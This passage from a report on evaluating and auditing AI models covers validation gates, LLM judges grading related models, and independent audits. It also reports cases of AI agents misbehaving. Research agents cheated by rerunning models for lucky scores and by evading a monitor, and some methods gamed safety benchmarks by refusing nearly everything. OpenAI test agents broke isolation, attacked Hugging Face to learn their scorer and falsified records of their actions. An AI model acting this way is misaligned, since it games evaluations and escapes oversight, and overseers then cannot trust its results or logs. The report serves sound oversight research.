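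With 200 independent candidates, the winner's bias grows only to 1.9 points. But suppose the developers divide the 200 attempts into ten rounds of 20 and test small variations on the previous winner in each round. If these variations differ half as much in quality and in bias as new ideas do, each round adds about 0.66 points of bias, for a total of about 6.6 points.

In this model, quality rises by 6.6 points as well, so the search may be worth doing. It does harm if the bias comes from something bad for users, as with GPT-4o, or if the developers run out of real improvements before they run out of changes that raise only the score. Once the real improvements run out, each round adds 0.9 points to the score through bias alone.

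Withholding exact scores slows such a search, as it does with adaptive reuse. But neither reporting only pass or fail nor setting a smaller error budget can make a biased measure accurate, because both limit only mistakes as that measure defines them.

### Models that grade themselves or their relatives

Paying people to grade free-text answers is expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge. If the judge is the candidate itself, its predecessor or another model from the same family, it may share the candidate's preferences and factual errors.

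Even a mild preference in the judge can get a candidate through the gate when it is no better than the incumbent. Suppose human readers would find the two equally good, but the judge is closely related to the candidate and picks the candidate's answer in 55% of pairs. With the hospital's 5% rule, the candidate passes about 64% of the time on 400 new pairs, instead of 5%, and almost always on 4,000.

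Shared mistakes can lead the gate to prefer the worse model, even if the judge has no bias toward a familiar style and no information about which model wrote each answer. Suppose one candidate answers 80% of questions correctly, and a related judge accepts half of its wrong answers. The candidate scores 90%. An unrelated candidate answers 85% correctly, but the judge accepts only a fifth of its wrong answers, so it scores 88%.

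The problem is more extreme when the same model writes the labels for both training and testing. Suppose this model gets 10% of yes-or-no labels wrong in a consistent way. A candidate that imitates it perfectly scores 100%, although only 90% of its answers are correct. Another candidate is right 94% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the labelling model's. It agrees with the labels on 0.94 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.1 = 85.2% of cases, so the better candidate scores almost 15 points lower. Human reviewers could find out which candidate is better by labelling only the cases on which the two disagree.

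In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-5, an earlier model, o3, graded its own answers and those of its successors. It listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them with a web browser. It found more than five times as many errors in its own answers as in those of gpt-5-thinking. A preference for its own answers cannot explain this result, because it would have narrowed the gap. If both models had learned the same falsehood, both could have looked more accurate than they were, but the browser at least gave o3 outside evidence to check against.

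To measure such a preference, testers need human verdicts on the same answers. Counting how often a judge chooses its own answer isn't enough, because its answers may really be better. They can instead have people grade a random sample without knowing which model wrote what, and use the results to correct the judge's average:

$$\text{corrected score}=\bar J_{\text{all}}+\left(\bar H_{\text{sample}}-\bar J_{\text{sample}}\right),$$

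where $\bar J$ is the judge's average grade and $\bar H$ the human average. The testers have to make this correction separately for each model, since the judge may favour one of them.

The judge saves less human work than it may seem to. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and people grade 400 of its answers. Those grades alone give a score with a standard error of 2 points. If the judge grades 10,000 answers, including those 400, and agrees with people on 90% of them, the corrected score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. With 75% agreement, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so the testers would do better to ignore the judge.

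OpenAI reports 75% agreement between people and another of its GPT-5 fact-checkers. But when its staff examined the disagreements, they found that the fact-checker tended to correctly identify more errors than people had. The correction assumes that human grades are right, so it would have introduced errors in this case.

A judge from another company is less likely to recognise a familiar style, but it may have learned the same misconceptions from the same web pages. The independence of its measure can be checked against human grades or, better, against outcomes such as whether a program runs.

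### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, had AI agents search for training methods and tried to keep some of their measures out of the search. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests, in small open-weight models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing methods, training the model for about half an hour per method and receiving scores from a separate evaluator.

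| Measure | What the agents could see | What the researchers used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five safety benchmarks per fault | Names, starting scores, hints and a score after every attempt, but no test questions | Guiding the search |
| Three tests of general ability | Whether the method had passed | Rejecting harmful methods |
| One held-out benchmark per fault | At most that it existed | Choosing among the leading methods |
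| Petri, in which one model stages conversations to provoke the fault and a judge scores them | No scores | The final test |

(On the held-out benchmark, the paper is inconsistent. The main text says that the agents' briefing never mentioned it, and an appendix says that the briefing noted its existence.)

Chen and colleagues call the held-out benchmark a validation set, in the machine-learning sense. In this report's terms it is tuning data, because they used it to choose which of the leading methods to test further. Before making that choice, they took the method that ranked first on the visible benchmarks and report that it beat the untrained model on all ten faults in the held-out benchmark. The Petri tests then served as the validation stream. In those tests, the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every fault and conversation length.

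The held-out tests varied in how independent they were of the benchmarks the agents were optimising. The power-seeking test used unseen games from one of those benchmarks. The privacy test also came from one of them, using an unseen part that covered European data protection law. Both tests had new cases but much the same measure. The test for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, used a different dataset and had the model work with tools. Success on that test is better evidence that the behaviour itself had changed.

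In a side experiment, agents could see only one prompt-injection benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed it by 2.0%. The researchers repeated the experiment for harmful requests, with three teams that each saw one benchmark. Every team improved its score on the benchmark it saw, but the winning methods' average change on the benchmarks their teams had not seen was within 0.03 of zero.

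On two of those three benchmarks, methods gained the most points by refusing more requests of every kind. Methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% and 95.2% of the gap, compared with 28.6% and 43.1% for those that passed. One rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests. New harmful requests would not have exposed the excessive refusal, because a model that refuses nearly everything would refuse those too.

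Several visible measures make such shortcuts harder, but the last gains may still be specific to those measures. For two faults, Chen and colleagues ran Petri on methods from different places in the ranking. On deception, where lower scores are safer, a method near the bottom scored 8.1, one near the middle scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Moving from the middle of the ranking to the top therefore added little improvement that Petri could detect. The researchers warn that four methods per fault are too few to show whether the benefit levels off.

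The check on general ability was independent but not very sensitive. For all ten faults, the winning methods lowered scores on a test of following instructions, and for five of the faults the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. All the methods passed because, with 200 test prompts, the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

Another experiment used Petri scores to guide the search. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and, after about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, had closed 72%. This is an impressive search result but weaker evidence of alignment than the main study's Petri scores, because the measure was no longer independent of the search. In the main study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 staged and judged the conversations.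 If it did so here too, the model was also graded by a closely related model.

The agents' supervision raises the same concern. Opus 4.8 wrote the methods, and another copy of Opus 4.8 approved the code. After the runs, an automated monitor searched the transcripts for cheating, and Opus 4.8 reviewed what it flagged. Cheating was confirmed in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, an agent had rerun the same model hoping to get a higher score by chance, deliberately exploiting the winner's curse. In ten, an agent had copied a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor. None of the 39 became a reported method.

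Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal intentions to cheat in its written reasoning. But the count of 39 can't show how many cases the monitor missed. To estimate that, people or an unrelated model would have to check a random sample of the transcripts the monitor cleared.

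## Independent audit and incident review

People can audit a monitor by checking a random sample of the transcripts it has cleared. The hospital's quality office audits the gate in much the same way. It tests the versions that passed the gate on data from patients whose records neither the developers nor the testers have used, and compares the results with those that led to the promotion.

### What an audit adds to a sound gate

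Promotion tests overstate the gains of the versions that pass them, even if every test uses new cases. Suppose many candidates are each truly two points better than the incumbent and disagree with it on 44 of 400 cases. To pass the hospital's 5% test, a candidate must be right on at least 28 of the 44, which puts it at least 3 points ahead. About a third of the candidates pass, and those that do appear 3.8 points better on average. A hospital that added up the gains from its promotion tests would think its alarm was improving almost twice as fast as it was. Gains measured on audit cases don't have this bias, because those cases had no influence on which versions passed.

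One month's audit cases are too few to show whether a single promotion was right. The quality office runs the promoted version and its predecessor on the same 200 cases, and if the two disagree on 11% of them, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points. The standard error of the average difference over twelve promotions is 0.7 points, which is small enough to show whether the promotions have helped overall.

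Estimating how often promotions were mistaken takes far more data, because auditors must judge each promotion separately. A company with heavy traffic could pick 15 past promotions at random and run each promoted version and its predecessor on 4,400 new cases. For each pair, it would label only the 480 or so cases on which the two versions disagree, which would give a standard error of half a percentage point. If 3 of the 15 promoted versions turned out no better than their predecessors, the estimated share of mistaken promotions would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 48%. The gate can't provide even this rough estimate, because the share depends on how many inadequate candidates the developers submit.

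An audit can also find harm that the gate doesn't measure. The hospital's gate counts correct answers, but the quality office can check how quickly nurses respond to the alarm, whether they have begun to ignore it, and whether it works worse for some patients. The GPT-4o update that made the model flattering would have passed an audit that counted only thumbs-up ratings.

Cases where staff overrule a model are another source of evidence. Two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, told banks to track them. Their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) says a model probably needs revision if staff overrule it often or if their changes consistently improve its results. At the hospital, the equivalent is a nurse dismissing an alert.

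Some audit work needs no patients. An auditor reading the files may find that the testers retested a failed candidate, or that the person who approved a version had also helped build it.

### Who sees the results

The quality office should hold the audit cases and a working copy of every promoted version, so it can run a test without asking the developers. The clerk assigns the audit cases at random, because developers who supplied them could leave out awkward patients without meaning to.

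Managers need to know the average gain from promotions, any broken rules and any harm to patients. If patients are in danger, the developers need the details at once, including the cases. Once the developers have seen those cases, the audit office can't use them as independent evidence and has to draw new ones. It can hold back other details, such as monthly scores for each ward, so that they don't become targets for the developers.

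An audit used to decide whether to keep each update becomes a second validation stream. Suppose the hospital keeps a promoted version only if it gets at least as many of the 200 audit cases right as its predecessor. If the two versions are equally good and disagree on 22 cases, the new one is kept about 58% of the time. The versions that are kept appear 1.6 percentage points more accurate than their predecessors on average, even though they are no better.

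The quality office can avoid this bias by including the versions the hospital rolled back in its average. It needs cases from a later month to check whether the rollbacks were right. The hospital should still act on bad audit results, but it can't treat the results that triggered a rollback as an independent check of that rollback.

### Records for reconstructing a promotion

Months after a promotion, an auditor should be able to work out what the hospital tested and why it approved the result. The table shows what the record of January's promotion would contain. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file.

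| Record | January's entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Fingerprints of the weights, the alarm threshold and the software that prepares the inputs | Whether the version in service is the one that passed |
| Data lineage | Patient and case numbers used for fitting and tuning, and any earlier versions the candidate was built from | Whether the developers had already used a test patient |
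| Test plan | 400 new cases and a 5% limit on the p-value, dated before the test | Whether anyone changed the rule after seeing results |
| Attempts | Six versions compared in tuning, one candidate tested, no repeated or abandoned tests | How many chances there were to pass by luck |
| Result | Candidate alone right on 36 cases, version 1 alone on 16 | Whether the p-value is correct |
| Approver | Name, date and any exception granted | Whether the approver was independent of the developers |

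Failed attempts are easy to leave out of a candidate's file because nothing went into service. But without them, a candidate that passed on its fifth try would look as if it had been tested only once.

Balachandran's procedure for comparing two models on live traffic produces a compact record of each test, with the tolerated loss, the confidence level, the verdict, the number of labels used, when the test stopped and the outcome for each subgroup. At the hospital, such a record might show that a candidate was safe to within one point at 95% confidence, after 310 labels and 6,200 patients, with separate results for each ward. Software could block a promotion if the tolerance was looser than hospital policy allows.

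Balachandran calls the procedure an audit, but it is a gate in the terms used here because it decides promotions. Its record would fill the rows for the test plan and the result. An auditor would also need the model's fingerprint, the data lineage, the earlier attempts and the approver's name to reconstruct the whole promotion. The auditor should also relabel a sample of the cases, since a correctly formatted record can be based on wrong labels.

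The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to keep an inventory of all their models, including recently retired ones. The inventory was supposed to list restrictions on use, exceptions to policy, the people responsible for development and validation, and how long each model should remain valid. The regulators also told banks to let only approved people change a model's code and to log every change.

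There is less evidence on how well such records work in practice. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, audit logs, records of data origins and similar tools. Many proposed a design or prototype, but fewer tested one under realistic conditions or over a long period. The reviewers often disagreed at first about which studies to include, so another team might have chosen a different set. Still, the shortage of long-term tests is a good reason not to assume that a complete log leads to a good audit.

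### Following one incident at the hospital

Suppose the hospital has since promoted version 3, and one night a dialysis patient collapses without an alarm. The hospital puts version 2 back into service the same day. Before anyone repairs version 3, the quality office copies it, along with its alarm threshold, its log of alerts and the exact inputs it received that night.

The original inputs matter because hospital records keep changing. The patient's potassium result arrived two hours after the collapse, but the database now shows it as if it had always been there. If the developers run version 3 on the current record, it raises an alarm, and they might conclude that the nurse missed it. If they run it on the inputs from that night, it raises no alarm. Version 3 treats a missing potassium result as normal, and dialysis patients' results often arrive late.

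The office then looks for why the fault did not show up in any of the three streams. The clerk had drawn them all from completed records, so every test of version 3 had included late results that the model would not have on the ward.

Even with correct inputs, the promotion test might have missed the fault. If dialysis patients make up 2% of cases, a test on 400 cases includes about eight of them. If four of those eight deteriorate, detecting 40% of the deteriorations instead of 80% would lower the overall score by only 0.4 points. To notice such a fault, the testers would have to include extra dialysis patients and report their results separately.

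For the repair, the office searches its archive for dialysis patients whose records have not been used in any stream and rebuilds their inputs as they stood at the time. It finds 120 who deteriorated and 120 who did not. It gives half of each group to the developers and reserves the other half for a later check. The patients who did not deteriorate are necessary because a model could otherwise pass by raising an alarm for everyone on dialysis.

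The developers train a repaired version, which detects 57 of the 60 deteriorations in their half. On the 60 reserved deteriorations, it detects 45, compared with 24 for version 3 and 48 (80%) for version 2. The repaired version is much better than version 3, but these results are no evidence that the hospital should replace version 2. Comparing its 57 detections with version 2's 48 would wrongly suggest an improvement, because it detected 57 mainly because the developers had fitted it to those patients.

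Collecting only patients whom version 3 had missed would also have been a mistake. A replacement that was no better overall would look like an improvement, because it would get many of those cases right and its own new errors would be left out of the collection. Suppose two versions are each right on 80% of cases and disagree on 11%. Each then corrects the other on 5.5% of all cases, which is more than a quarter of the other's errors. The office avoids this problem by selecting patients because they were on dialysis, whether or not version 3 missed them.

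If the developers try again, the reserved patients no longer provide an entirely fresh test. The office can report only pass or fail and correct for the number of attempts, or it can keep part of the reserve for a final test. Any repaired version must also pass the ordinary gate, since the repair may have made it worse for other patients.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the break-in. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

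*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

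The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They worked from a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and closed it to its own researchers as well.

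The investigators originally planned to spend only two days on site, and they started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way can show how agents behaved during an attack, but it is little help in estimating how many stayed out of it. After the investigators asked how OpenAI had assembled the data and pointed out gaps, the company invited them back twice and added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

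To test whether the larger set was complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any auditor who depends on a developer for data can use this kind of check if there is a second record to sample from.

The agreed scope left out most of what reviewers would need to judge a repair. OpenAI limited the review to 26 June–13 July, which excluded related behaviour during training since May and a later compromise of its own systems. The investigators also agreed not to assess how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would help. They could therefore establish much of what the agents had done, but not which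 earlier test should have caught it or whether a later model would do it again.

METR had called for broader inquiries that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedies address its causes. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

The evidence was not entirely reliable. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The examples investigators found were all small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler falsification. OpenAI had also copied the message board only after agents had gained enough control to edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues think significant tampering with the board is unlikely, but the case still shows why developers should store a model's logs where the model cannot access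 them.

There was too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described an act of deception without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that their analysis agents had lied, but were not confident they would have noticed. The human investigators were independent, but much of what they judged had first been analysed by a model that may have been biased towards the agents under investigation.

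### Cost and dependence on the developer

At ten minutes a case, labeling the quality office's 200 monthly cases takes 400 hours a year, and the 240 dialysis patients would add another 40. Outside reviewers also need time to learn an unfamiliar system, and the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to weigh that time against the benefit. METR's investigators thought one word was the name of a project phase until their third visit, when they learned it was the name of an agent.

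METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from the company and still depends on developers to keep giving it access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators write that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it.

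METR's work with Anthropic shows how much reviewers' access can vary within one company. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had only one internal document to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of its report and extensive other data. Anthropic could again make redactions, but METR could disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether any findings depended on it.

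With this deeper access, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the public report understated how much Anthropic's AI development was accelerating. The redactions also limited what METR could publish about its estimates, and an Anthropic co-founder conceded that this made METR's work harder for others to check.

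In October 2026, under a separate arrangement, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need permission to publish. Even METR cannot access customer data or the design of the models.

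OpenAI later announced assessments by METR and three other organisations. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which employees they interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the objection identifies a real weakness. A developer who chooses the reviewers, the interviewees and the documents can influence the outcome without editing the report. A developer can also stop inviting strict reviewers, and the published reviews would then come mostly from lenient ones.

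An auditor can limit this influence by agreeing on access before an incident, choosing interviewees and cases at random from complete lists, and publishing what the developer refused to provide. These measures don't help if the developer can decline the audit altogether.

### Independent people and independent data in the rules

The 2011 bank guidance separated people's roles much as the three streams separate data. Validators reviewed the model developers' work, and generally had no part in building or using the model and no stake in the outcome. Internal auditors then checked whether the validators had done their work properly. An auditor who had helped validate models was not supposed to assess the overall system.

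The Federal Reserve and OCC also recommended that banks compare a model's forecasts with real outcomes from a period that the developers had not used. Good results on cases set aside during development were no substitute. After adjusting a model, a bank was to test the old and new versions against the same later outcomes. If the new version did no better, it probably needed more work before it replaced the old one. The agencies did not ask for a separate set of outcomes for auditors.

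On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the earlier guidance. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still calls for critical review by experts with "sufficient independence", but gives more weight to the rigour of the review than to how a bank organises it. It mentions internal audit only for banks that include it in their model risk management. Comparing forecasts with outcomes from a separate period is now one option among several, and the guidance no longer calls for a yearly review.

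The new guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The EU's AI Act puts the main duties on the company that provides a high-risk system. Balachandran argues for keeping a record of every promotion, citing Article 72, which requires providers to monitor such systems after release, and Article 12, which requires logs. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. According to the National Law Review, a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

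| Rule | Independent people | Independent data |
|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance of 2011, now replaced | Recommended for validation and again for internal audit | Recommended: outcomes from a period not used in development |
| US bank guidance of 2026 | Recommended, but the bank decides how to organise it | Optional |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Not required; the manufacturer may run its own tests | Recommended: test data kept from the developers |
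| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 72 and 73 | Not required for monitoring, which is the provider's job | Logs and monitoring data, but no separate test set |

None of these rules requires outside auditors with test data that only they hold. Independent auditors who rely on the developer's data can find faulty reasoning and broken rules, but they may not notice missing cases. If the developer holds independent test data, it can get an unbiased score from that data once, but outsiders can't tell whether it ran the test several times.

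The 2026 bank guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, the kinds of system involved in the GPT-4o update and the Hugging Face attack. KPMG (2026) reports that US bank regulators plan to ask for information on how banks should manage the risks of such models.
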